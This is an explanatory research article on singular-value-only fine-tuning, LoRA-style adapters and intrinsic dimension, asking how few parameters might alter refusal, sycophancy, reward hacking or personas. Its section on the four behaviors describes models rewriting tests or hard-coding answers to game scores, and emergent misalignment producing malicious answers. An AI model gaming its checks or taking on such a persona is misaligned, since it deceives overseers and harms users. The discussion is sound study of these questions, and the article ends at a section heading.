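# Singular-Value-Only Fine-Tuning and the Dimension of Alignment Behaviors in Language Models

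## Singular values, adapters and the behaviors in question

Singular-value-only fine-tuning is a way of retraining a language model while leaving almost everything in it fixed. A model keeps what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Any such matrix splits into separate channels, each of which carries one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output at a certain strength, and the method trains the strengths and nothing else. Other techniques use even fewer numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained 13 numbers in a model of about 7.6 billion and reached 91% on a set of grade-school math problems. (The untrained model's score is 76% in the paper's text and 88% in one of its tables, so the size of the gain is unclear.)

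If a few numbers can also switch a model's refusals, flattery or malicious persona on or off, the behavior may be simple, like a dial that earlier training had already built. Or the count may be small mostly because the rest of the model supplies so much of the behavior, in which case the count can mislead. Telling these apart requires knowing what each method can change and exactly what a researcher has counted as the behavior. The experiments on singular values alone in *Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025) cover math, coding, reasoning and questions about images. Direct tests on refusal, sycophancy, reward hacking or personas are scarce, so most of what researchers know about those four comes from related methods.

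### A weight matrix as a set of channels

Inside a language model, text takes the form of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A weight matrix W turns one vector x into another, Wx. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and the entries of W are the weights. Here is a small case, with two numbers in and two out:

```
W  =  |  2   1 |
      | -1  -2 |
```

W maps an input (a, b) to (2a + b, −a − 2b). It maps (1, 1) to (3, −3), which is three times (1, −1), and it maps (1, −1) to (1, 1). In other words, W triples the component of the input along (1, 1) and outputs it along (1, −1), and it outputs the component along (1, −1) along (1, 1) without changing its size. The two input directions are perpendicular, and so are the two output directions. Since every input is a mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1), these two facts determine W completely.

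The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a description of this kind for every matrix. It writes W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions and the columns of U are the output directions, all scaled to length 1; together they are the singular vectors. Σ holds the channel strengths on its diagonal, from largest to smallest, and zeros elsewhere. These strengths are the singular values, or the spectrum. In the example:

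- channel 1 has input direction v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, output direction u₁ = (1, −1)/√2 and strength σ₁ = 3;
- channel 2 has input direction v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, output direction u₂ = (1, 1)/√2 and strength σ₂ = 1.

The output for any input x is then the sum σ₁u₁(v₁ᵀx) + σ₂u₂(v₂ᵀx), with more terms for a larger matrix, and no term depends on any other.

We now change only the strengths. Doubling σ₁ alone turns the output for (1, 1) from (3, −3) into (6, −6) and changes all four entries of W. Setting σ₁ to zero makes the output for (1, 1) zero. Multiplying σ₁ by −1 reverses the channel, so (1, 1) now gives (−3, 3). Strictly, a singular value is never negative, so a fresh SVD of the new matrix would list the strength as 3 and put the minus sign into one of the singular vectors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* that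 flipping the signs of both vectors of a channel leaves the matrix unchanged. Flipping only one reverses the channel. The algebra allows this reversal, but whether training ever uses it is an empirical question.

No choice of strengths can make the input (1, 1) produce any output along (1, 1), because the matrix has no channel from one to the other. Changing the strengths can produce only matrices with rows of the form (p, q) and (−q, −p), which make up a two-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional space of 2×2 matrices. Even the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, lies outside that slice.

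This restriction applies only to the singular directions, and most inputs are mixtures of them. The input (1, 0) contains equal parts of both channels, so its output changes direction when their relative strengths change. Doubling σ₁, for example, moves the output from (2, −1) to (3.5, −2.5). A suitable pair of strengths can produce any output for that one input, but the same two strengths also determine the output for (0, 1). A real matrix has thousands of channels, and a typical input touches many of them, so rescaling can still change a model's behavior considerably.

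### What each method may change

Singular-value-only training puts one multiplier on each channel:

W' = U(Σ·diag(z))Vᵀ

Here z is a list of trained multipliers, one per singular value, and setting them all to one leaves the original matrix unchanged. Sun and colleagues call their version SVF, for singular value fine-tuning. *Transformer²*, an explanation from their company, Sakana AI, describes the multipliers as "amplifiers" and "dampeners". In its made-up example, a matrix with five channels gets the multipliers 1, 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0.5 for a math task, and the zero shuts off the third channel.

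Several related methods can be mistaken for singular-value-only fine-tuning. The simplest variant in *SVFT* (2024) trains only the singular values, but its other variants add entries off the diagonal of the middle matrix, which let one channel's input feed another channel's output. Yu and colleagues' method trains a full square block of numbers for the strongest channels, so it mixes those channels as well as rescaling them, although they describe it as training only "spectral coefficients". In *VectorFit*, Hegde, Kaur and Tiwari (2025) train the singular values, which they confusingly call the "singular vector", and the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. Results from methods that train these additional parameters are relevant to singular-value-only training but do not test it.

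Zhou and Xie (2026) argue in *Fora* that rescaling singular values alone lacks the capacity to learn a demanding new task because it cannot represent interactions among channels. They use rescaling as one part of a larger method and apply it only to the weaker channels. *See Further for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that rescaling can reach the best matrix for a task only if that matrix has the same singular vectors as the old one, an assumption that may not hold.

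LoRA, the most common adapter, takes another route. An adapter is a small set of trained parameters added to a frozen model, and LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + AB

If W has m rows and n columns, then A is m×r and B is r×n. The inner dimension r is the rank, the largest number of independent channels the added part can have. One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. In *LoRA*, which writes the product as BA, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that the change a model needs to adapt has low rank. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank as high as 12,288.

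Unlike rescaling, LoRA can create new connections. In the 2×2 example, let A be the column (1, 1) and B the row (1, 1). The input (1, 1) then produces (5, −1), which is the old output (3, −3) plus (2, 2), a component along the direction that rescaling could not reach from this input. But rank-1 LoRA cannot double both channels at once, because that would require adding a second copy of W, which has rank 2.

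The difference matters more at realistic sizes. For one matrix of 4096 rows and 4096 columns, the counts are:

| Method | Trained numbers | Highest possible rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 16 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 1 |
| Singular values only | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Square block for the 64 strongest channels | 4,096 | 64 |

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 matrix can change all 4096 × 4096 entries, while LoRA of rank r trains (4096 + 4096) × r numbers. Singular-value-only training uses one number per channel, or 4096 in total, which is half as many as LoRA at rank 1. It can still change the matrix at full rank, because the rank of the change equals the number of channels that have a nonzero singular value and a multiplier that has moved away from 1. Hegde and colleagues checked this on a language model of 184 million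 parameters that they had fine-tuned on a grammar task, and found that the change had full rank in the layers they sampled.

So "few parameters" and "low rank" are different restrictions. The methods in the last two rows of the table both use 4,096 numbers, but one assigns a number to each channel and the other assigns a number to each connection among 64 of the channels. Even if rank-1 LoRA can install a behavior, rescaling may not be able to, although it can make changes of far higher rank.

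### Two ways of training

These methods determine which parameters can change during training, but not the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability it assigns to each next word, or piece of a word, in those answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and a program scores each one by a checkable rule, such as whether the final number is correct. Training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

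### The four behaviors and their scores

A claim that a handful of parameters removes a behavior means that some score fell past some threshold. The scores differ a great deal, even for refusal, which looks like the easiest of the four behaviors to measure.

Refusal is declining to do what a user asks. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only if it contains a sentence in which the assistant itself says that it cannot, will not or is not allowed to help. Warnings and silent changes of subject don't count, but a refusal sentence does, even when the requested content follows it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels responses by what the model delivers. A disclaimer followed by usable harmful content is compliance, and an on-topic answer that lacks usable specifics is a refusal, whatever its wording. The same response can therefore get opposite labels under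 the two schemes. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer, through hedged or partial help, to a reply that lectures the user and refuses even safe, related requests.

Researchers usually report how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal). These rates need different tests because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains, a classifier that looks for unsafe content will correctly label a needless refusal as safe and so miss it. The over-refusal test that takes the least compute is a search for stock phrases. *INSEP* (2026) searches the first 150 characters of a reply for 23 of them, such as "I cannot". Using a second language model as a judge is more flexible, and a good judge comes close to human agreement. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, the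 best of seven automatic methods matched the human label on 95.1% of 2,250 responses, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.9%.

Searching for refusal phrases can mislead in experiments that alter weights. A model broken by an edit may produce gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases, so the search would wrongly indicate that refusal is gone. To avoid this error, the judge in *INSEP* also checks whether the reply is coherent and whether it directly attempts the request.

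Sycophancy is a model's tendency, as *PARROT* (2025) puts it, to align with, validate or flatter a user's views even at the cost of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces how the measures have multiplied, from early tests of whether a model repeats the user's preferred answer to later ones of how fast it gives way over several turns of pressure. Three measures in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) give a fair idea of the range:

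- how often a model drops a correct answer for a wrong one when the user objects;
- how often it agrees with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology;
- how often it protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

Each score is a fraction of responses, but it's far from obvious that the scores measure the same thing. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the text could tell the modes apart just 57.8% of the time, yet from layer 14 onward the model's internal activations separated them perfectly. If that holds up, a small edit that lowers one sycophancy score may leave the others unchanged. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy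 in the literature, but no research that evaluated whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A coding model might rewrite the tests meant to check its program, or hard-code the expected answers. RLVR is prone to this because a rule that a program can check seldom covers everything the developer wanted. Researchers usually measure reward hacking by building tasks with a known loophole and counting the attempts that use it, or by comparing the training score with a second check that the exploit doesn't satisfy.

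A persona is a stable character that shows across a model's answers in its tone, opinions and self-descriptions. Developers can train one deliberately or produce one by accident, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data leads to broad bad behavior. For example, a model trained to write insecure code starts giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The usual test is to ask the model open-ended questions far from the training data and have a judge model rate each answer for alignment and coherence. Researchers report the share of answers, often only of the coherent ones, that the judge rates as misaligned. For milder traits, the judge rates how strongly the trait shows.

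Researchers can also measure a trait internally with a persona direction, which is a direction in the model's activations whose strength raises or lowers the trait. They calculate how far an activation points along that direction, without using a judge. This measurement is only a proxy for behavior, and an edit to the weights could change it while the answers stay much the same.

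## What a small number of trainable parameters measures

The number of parameters that must be trained to change a behavior mostly reflects how common the weight settings that produce the behavior are, for geometric reasons. If training 13 numbers is enough, it doesn't follow that the behavior depends on 13 things inside the model or that it sits in a small part of the weights.

### Lines, planes and solution sets

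A model with D weights is a point in a D-dimensional space, with one coordinate per weight. The solution set of a behavior contains every point at which the model shows that behavior to a given standard. Training starts at one point and tries to reach the set. A method with d trained numbers can search only a d-dimensional slice of the space, or subspace, that passes through the starting point. (LoRA's slices are curved, because it multiplies two trained matrices together, but the idea is similar.)

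Suppose a model has three weights, x, y and z, that training starts at (0, 0, 0), and that the behavior appears whenever x + y + z = 1. The solutions form a plane, which has two of the three dimensions, so its codimension, the number of dimensions it lacks, is 1. If we pick a random direction, say (2, −1, 3), and train only the distance t along it, the weights become (2t, −t, 3t). Their sum is 4t, so the behavior appears at t = 1/4. Almost any other direction would also work. The exceptions are directions whose entries sum to zero, which run parallel to the plane, and a random draw has probability zero of picking one.

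A more demanding behavior might require x = 1 and y = 1, while z can be anything. These solutions form a line, which has codimension 2. Moving along (2, −1, 3) would require both 2t = 1 and −t = 1, which no t can satisfy. A random line through the starting point misses the solution line with probability 1. Two random directions succeed, because two trained numbers can satisfy two equations. If the only solution is the point (1, 1, 1), training needs all three numbers.

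Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion of Co-dimension* that the same rule holds in any number of dimensions. If the solution set is flat and has codimension k, a random slice of k or more dimensions meets it with probability 1, and a random slice of fewer dimensions meets it with probability 0. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dimensions that suffices, which here is k.

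*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) illustrates intrinsic dimension with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group has to sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions, so training ten numbers is enough to reach one.

Each random direction moves all 1,000 weights at once, so the ten numbers don't correspond to ten particular weights, and a fresh draw of ten directions leads to a different solution. Changing only ten weights, one from each group, can also solve the problem, but there are 100¹⁰ ways to choose them and none is better than the rest. The intrinsic dimension is therefore the number of conditions that the weights must meet together. When it is low, there are many solutions. It doesn't show where in the weights the behavior is located, or whether it is localized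 at all.

### Early measurements

For a real network nobody can write the conditions down, so Li and colleagues estimated their number by experiment. They froze a network at its random starting weights θ₀, drew a random matrix P with d columns, and trained only the d numbers in v, with the weights set to

θ = θ₀ + Pv

They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A handwritten-digit classifier with 199,210 weights reached that level at d ≈ 750.

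Two of their results support the idea that d measures how many conditions the task imposes rather than the size of the network. Across 20 networks whose weight counts differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension changed by a factor of only 1.33, so almost every added weight added one dimension of redundancy. A network that needed about 750 numbers to learn the digit images with their true labels needed about 190,000 when the labels were random. Random labels share no pattern, so memorizing them imposes far more conditions.

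Two years later, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pre-trained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 trainable parameters to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's score at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer. The team also pre-trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling as pre-training went on, although those tasks were not part of pre-training.

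The 90% threshold is lenient. Suppose full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers. The threshold is then 76.5%, and guessing gets 50%, so a model that just meets the threshold has made about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. Li and colleagues chose 90% partly because the number of dimensions needed to match the baseline completely varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as the number of weights.

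### Where the flat picture breaks down

Solution sets can be curved. Araya and colleagues compare a plane in three dimensions with the surface of a sphere. A random line can miss the sphere, even though both surfaces are two-dimensional and counting dimensions suggests that the line should meet either one. Under their strict definition, which requires the random slice to hit the set with probability 1, any bounded solution set has the largest possible intrinsic dimension, which is 3 in this case. For practical use, they suggest looser versions, such as accepting a success rate slightly below 1.

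A second problem matters more for behaviors. Small changes to the weights usually don't push a model across the threshold that defines a behavior, such as refusing at least 95% of harmful requests. The solution set therefore extends a little in every direction. Strictly speaking, its codimension is zero, and what matters is how large it looks from the starting point. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, compare this to looking into the night sky in one random direction and hoping to see the moon, which is more likely the closer you are to it.

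Suppose the solutions fill a ball of radius 1 in three-dimensional space. A random line through the starting point hits the ball about 0.5% of the time if the ball's center is 10 units away, 13% of the time at 2 units and 58% of the time at 1.1 units, even though the ball's size and the number of trained parameters are the same in each case.

Larsen and colleagues work out the general case for very many dimensions, where the odds switch sharply from near 0 to near 1 as d grows. One of their examples is a bowl-shaped loss, where loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Let rᵢ be how far the weights can stray along direction i before the loss exceeds the allowed level, and let R be the distance from the starting point to the bottom of the bowl. The number of trained dimensions needed is then roughly at most

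D − Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

A direction with a lot of slack (rᵢ much larger than R) contributes nearly 1 to the sum, so it needs no trained parameter, while a direction with little slack contributes nearly 0 and needs one. The intrinsic dimension is then roughly the number of directions in which the weights have to be precise, given how far away training starts.

Their experiments on small image classifiers fit this account. Success rose sharply from 0 to 1 at a threshold, which was higher for a stricter accuracy target and lower after a few steps of ordinary training. The effect of earlier training matters for language models because fine-tuning starts from weights that have already been trained extensively. A small count may therefore largely reflect a good starting point. The fall in intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues saw during pre-training is consistent with this.

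Finally, a slice can contain a solution that training fails to find. Araya and colleagues tested this with data generated by a network with 20 hidden neurons. For ten inputs and a trained network of 1,200 weights, they predicted an intrinsic dimension between 260 and 320, and the measured value fell within that range. With 30 or 50 inputs, training needed more dimensions than the theoretical maximum, which means it failed to find solutions that existed in smaller slices. So a failed run with few parameters is weak evidence that a behavior needs more parameters.

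### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A successful experiment with a tiny adapter might support any of three claims. The existence claim is that some small subspace contains a solution, the abundance claim is that almost any random subspace of the same size contains one, and the uniqueness claim is that only one direction works.

The weakest claim is that there exists a small set of parameters that can be trained to produce the behavior. A single successful run establishes this, but the claim is nearly trivial. For any fully fine-tuned model, a straight line connects the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, and training one number, the distance along that line, can recover the whole fine-tuned model. Training a single parameter can therefore produce any behavior that fine-tuning can, provided that the right line has already been found.

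In a less extreme approach, Larsen and colleagues trained networks normally, extracted the main directions of the path the weights had taken, then returned to the starting weights and trained again within those directions only. Between 20 and 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy in networks with roughly 20,000 to 270,000 weights. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) similarly reports that subspaces taken from the course of training need about a tenth as many dimensions as random ones. In both cases, the subspace already contains much of what the first training run learned. A rank-1 adapter that makes a model misaligned is also evidence only that suitable directions exist, since training chooses them.

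To support the claim that working subspaces are abundant, a researcher has to draw many subspaces at random, without looking at the task, train in each one and report how often training succeeds. Larsen's team did this with up to ten runs at each dimension. Li and colleagues used three runs per setting in one set of experiments, and found that the choice of random subspace mattered little compared with the number of dimensions.

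Uniqueness is much harder to show, because a direction can succeed where random ones fail without being the only one that works. In the example with the solution line, random directions fail with probability 1, yet infinitely many directions succeed, since any direction that points at some part of the line will do. A better test is to block the favored direction, leave everything else free to train, and see whether the model can still learn the behavior. If it can, the direction was useful but not necessary. If the direction is unique, independent training runs should also arrive at it.

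Araya and colleagues cite a test of this kind in which training stalled when confined to a small set of directions but still worked with those directions removed. Earlier research had suggested that learning happens in those directions, because the updates during training line up with them. Anyone who claims that a behavior has a location in the weights needs to rule out the same outcome.

### From LoRA-XS to 13 parameters

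Between a fully random subspace and one copied from an earlier training run lies a third option, which is to take the directions from the model's own weights. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, do this with the singular vectors:

W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

Here U, Σ and V contain only the r strongest channels of W and stay frozen. Training changes only R, an r × r matrix, so the number of trainable parameters no longer depends on the size of W. The case for using the strongest channels rests on the assumption that fine-tuning changes the weights in much the same directions as pre-training did. How much the choice of directions matters evidently depends on the task. In the team's tests, singular vectors beat random directions on several language tasks, but random directions did about as well on SST-2, a sentiment classification test.

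LoRA-XS still needs at least one number per matrix, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. TinyLoRA, the method with which Morris and colleagues got down to 13, replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_qP_q)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix, and training changes only the weights v₁ to v_q. Groups of adapted matrices can share the same v, so in the extreme case one number controls every adapted matrix in the model.

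The main experiments use r = 2, which makes each P a grid of four numbers. Two of them rescale the two strongest channels, and the other two connect the input of one channel to the output of the other. Because of these connections, TinyLoRA is not singular-value-only fine-tuning, although it uses the same decomposition. The main test model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 blocks with seven adapted matrices each, 196 in total, so LoRA-XS would train 784 numbers at r = 2. TinyLoRA trains only 13, which limits its search to a 13-dimensional slice of that 784-dimensional space, but each step within the slice changes weights throughout the model.

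Because the slice is random, the method provides some evidence of abundance, but only in the neighborhood of the two strongest channels. A control with random directions in place of the top singular vectors would show how much that neighborhood contributes, but the paper doesn't include one.

### How large was the gain?

The 91% score comes from training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only an exactly correct final answer. With 120 trained numbers instead of 13, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning gave 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. For each number of trained parameters, Morris's team tried seven learning rates, averaged three runs at each rate, and kept the best average.

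The paper's two starting scores, 76% and 88%, come from different experiments. The 88% comes from a second set, which trains the model on harder problems from the MATH dataset and tests it on several benchmarks, including GSM8K. The gain there is 3.6 points, compared with 15 in the first set.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K | Untrained | 13 numbers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GSM8K | 76% | 91% | 15 points |
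| Trained on MATH | 88.2% | 91.8% | 3.6 points |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The baseline in the second setup comes from another group's evaluation, and 76.0% is also the score that the same table lists for the smaller 3B model. The prompts may also have differed. A scorer that requires an exact match can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, so part of the larger gain could come from learning the expected format. If 88.2% is the right baseline for both setups, supervised fine-tuning with 13 or 120 parameters lowered the model's score.

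The effect still appears when scores are averaged over GSM8K and five harder math tests. Training on MATH raises the model's average from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore gives about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

What the model learned is less clear. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already contained the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason they give is that Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. If so, some of the 13-parameter result may come from better access to memorized material, and Qwen would have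 started closer to the solution set described in the previous sections.

### Why reinforcement learning may need less capacity

Morris's team offers an explanation for the gap between the two training methods. A model that learns to imitate a written solution has to use capacity both on words that matter for getting the answer right and on words that reflect the writer's habits, because the training signal doesn't separate them. In reinforcement learning, the only outside information is the score, which is at most one bit per answer when answers are scored as right or wrong. Over many new attempts, features that help the model succeed repeatedly coincide with high scores, while irrelevant features average out.

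The numbers fit this account only loosely. With 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes through the data, the scores could supply up to 90,000 bits, but thirteen parameters at 16 bits each can store only 208. The weights therefore can't hold most of even this sparse signal. The argument explains why imitation is wasteful, but not why 208 bits are enough.

Another possible explanation is that the supervised runs imitated solutions the model hadn't written, whereas reinforcement learning worked with the model's own answers. Imitating an unfamiliar style might take many parameters, or might disrupt a way of reasoning that already worked. The authors acknowledge that results may change if the model trains on its own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters on the model's own correct solutions would help distinguish the two explanations.

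### Counting bits instead of parameters

We can't tell how much information 13 parameters can hold without knowing their precision, since a single number with enough digits could in principle encode an entire book. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters total 208 bits, so training can select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ models. The researchers fixed all of these models in advance when they chose the basis and drew the random matrices. Precision also affects performance. In tests on the 3B model, 32-bit parameters worked better than 16-bit ones even when the total number of bits was the same.

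The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns most of its knowledge in pre-training and that later training merely brings it to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by defining the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with free access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit.

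Some of these programs contain a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, some contain compressed training data and fine-tune the model when they run, and others contain the weights of an already trained adapter. A program's length includes both the Python script and the data. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the pre-trained OLMo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

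The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and adapters became competitive only at much greater lengths. If the 4,358-bit program is one of the prompts, the script accounts for 3,704 bits and the compressed examples for only about 650. A small amount of information can therefore redirect a model without changing its weights, so the success of a tiny adapter is not evidence that its weights store the skill, although it is commonly read that way.

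Bits are also a fairer measure than parameters because they include the description of the basis. Parameter counts leave it out, so they can be equally small for bases that take very different numbers of bits to describe. A random basis takes almost none, since a program can regenerate it from a short seed. The singular vectors take a line or two of code, since the program can calculate them from the model. But the line from the original weights to a fine-tuned model, which made it nearly trivial that a small solution exists, takes many bits, because the program would have to store the line itself or contain the data to find it again.

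Even so, a great deal of information stays off the books:

- The frozen model is free. At 16 bits per weight, the model behind the 13-parameter result takes up about 15 gigabytes, and the 26 trained bytes are useless without it.
- Software libraries are free too. Changing the programming environment shifts every length by up to some constant, which could easily exceed a few thousand bits. Comparisons within the study are therefore more meaningful than the figure of 4,358 taken alone.
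- The search is free. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the finished program and leave out the procedure that found it. Picking the best of seven learning rates adds less than three bits to a description, but finding the 13 numbers took thousands of problems and many training runs. For an attacker, the cost of finding a change can matter far more than the cost of storing it.

Earlier training can also greatly reduce the number of bits needed to adapt a model to a task. The pre-trained OLMo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further benefit, perhaps partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been post-trained, so the 13 numbers were a final adjustment to a model that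 others had already adapted.

All of these experiments concern skills: recognizing digits, matching sentences, solving math problems, translating and following formatting instructions. None measures refusal, sycophancy, reward hacking or a persona. Vergara-Browne's team writes "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research. They suggest using their measure to estimate how much a released model shortens the program for a dangerous task, but didn't test this.

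The geometry carries over, since any behavior with a score has a solution set, but the parameter counts don't, because they depend on the standard for success. A looser standard can only enlarge the solution set, and reaching a larger set never takes more dimensions. If refusal counts as removed whenever a search finds no refusal phrases, a test that broken models also pass, a handful of random parameters might well be enough. Requiring coherent and useful answers to harmful requests, and unchanged behavior everywhere else, shrinks the set and may raise the count considerably.

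## Experiments that train only the singular values

Training only the singular values modestly improves skills such as math and coding, using a small fraction of the parameters that LoRA usually trains. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on refusal, sycophancy, reward hacking or a persona. In the closest experiment, which was on honesty, the method had almost no effect, but that result comes from two training runs.

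### Reinforcement learning on the channel strengths

Sun and colleagues train SVF's multipliers, one per singular value, with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. Training adjusts the multipliers z to increase

J(z) = E[r · log p_z(answer)] − λ · KL(p_z ‖ p₀)

Here r is the reward, p_z gives the output probabilities of the modified model, and p₀ gives those of the original. The first term makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The team tried values of λ from 0 to 0.3 and kept the one that did best on validation questions.

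These are the accuracies before and after training, in percent:

| Model | Math (GSM8K) | Coding (MBPP-Pro) | Science questions (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.89 → 79.15 | 64.65 → 66.67 | 88.59 → 89.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.83 → 49.74 | 49.50 → 51.52 | 81.65 → 85.14 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.29 → 88.32 | 80.81 → 80.81 | 89.10 → 88.47 |

After training, the 8B Llama model answered 43 more of the 1,319 math test problems correctly. Mistral started with a lower score and gained more. The 70B model improved only in math, though the team adapted just half of its layers to save memory.

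Much of the math gain came from the MLP matrices, which process each word's vector separately. Rescaling them alone took the 8B model to 78.62% on GSM8K. Rescaling only the attention matrices, which move information between words, gave 76.19%, hardly more than the untrained score. Rescaling both gave 79.23%, but raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by only half a point.

That last version trains 0.58 million numbers, compared with 35.13 million for LoRA on the same kinds of matrices. It still trains about 45,000 times as many as TinyLoRA, which trains 13, because every channel of every adapted matrix has its own multiplier.

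### How good is the comparison with LoRA?

The paper's main comparison changes two things at once, because it trains singular values with reinforcement learning and LoRA by imitating written solutions. A set of further runs on the attention matrices of the 8B Llama model separates the two factors:

| GSM8K accuracy (untrained: 75.89%) | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only, 0.16 million numbers | 76.19% | 60.50% |
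| LoRA, 6.82 million numbers | 57.92% | 77.18% |

Each method held up under one kind of training and lost more than 15 points under the other. With reinforcement learning, LoRA collapsed at the start and never recovered, at any of the learning rates that Sun's team tried. But the rates they list for this test are high, from 0.0002 to 0.05. In *ESSA*, Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA on the same math problems with a related algorithm and a rate of 0.0001, and it reached 84.7%. LoRA may therefore have failed in the earlier test because its steps were too large, though *ESSA* used a different model, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The result is decent evidence that singular-value-only training is harder to break, but weak evidence that it learns better.

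Other small adapters also score close to SVF. IA3, which rescales activations, reached 78.01% on GSM8K, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of a change separately, reached 78.09%. SVF's lead of about one point is no larger than the sampling error on a test of this size.

The 60.50% is harder to explain. LoRA improved slightly by imitating the same solutions, so the solutions can't be the whole problem. Imitation can also work when training only singular values. The simplest variant in *SVFT*, which trains only the diagonal, learned by imitation and took Llama-3-8B to 69.22% on GSM8K with 0.48 million numbers, slightly better than rank-1 LoRA with 1.77 million. But that experiment adapted all the weight matrices, used a different set of 40,000 solutions and started from the model without chat training. A model that already solves three quarters of the problems in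 its own way can lose more accuracy by learning to copy different solutions. The effect of imitation matters for alignment behaviors because researchers often use it to install or remove them.

### Letting channels connect

The larger variants in *SVFT*, which also train connections between channels, write the new matrix as

W' = U(Σ + M)Vᵀ

and train selected entries of M, on and off the diagonal. In the 2×2 example from the start, setting m₂₁ = 2 links the input of channel 1 to the output of channel 2 and adds 1 to every entry of W, which is exactly the change that rank-1 LoRA made there and rescaling couldn't. With every entry of M free to train, the method can reach any matrix at all.

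The extra connections help on GSM8K:

| Method | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 40.34% | 73.50% | 69.22% |
| Diagonal and random off-diagonal entries | 50.03% | 76.81% | 75.90% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 32.97% | 72.40% | 68.84% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 43.06% | 76.57% | 75.89% |

For Llama-3-8B, the second row uses 13.1 million numbers, 27 times as many as the first, so the improvement could come from the connections or from having more numbers to train. A fair test would hold the number fixed, for instance by training a random subset of off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal. Whichever explanation is right, a purely diagonal method can't keep adding parameters, because the number of channels limits how many it can train.

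### Do the multipliers describe a skill?

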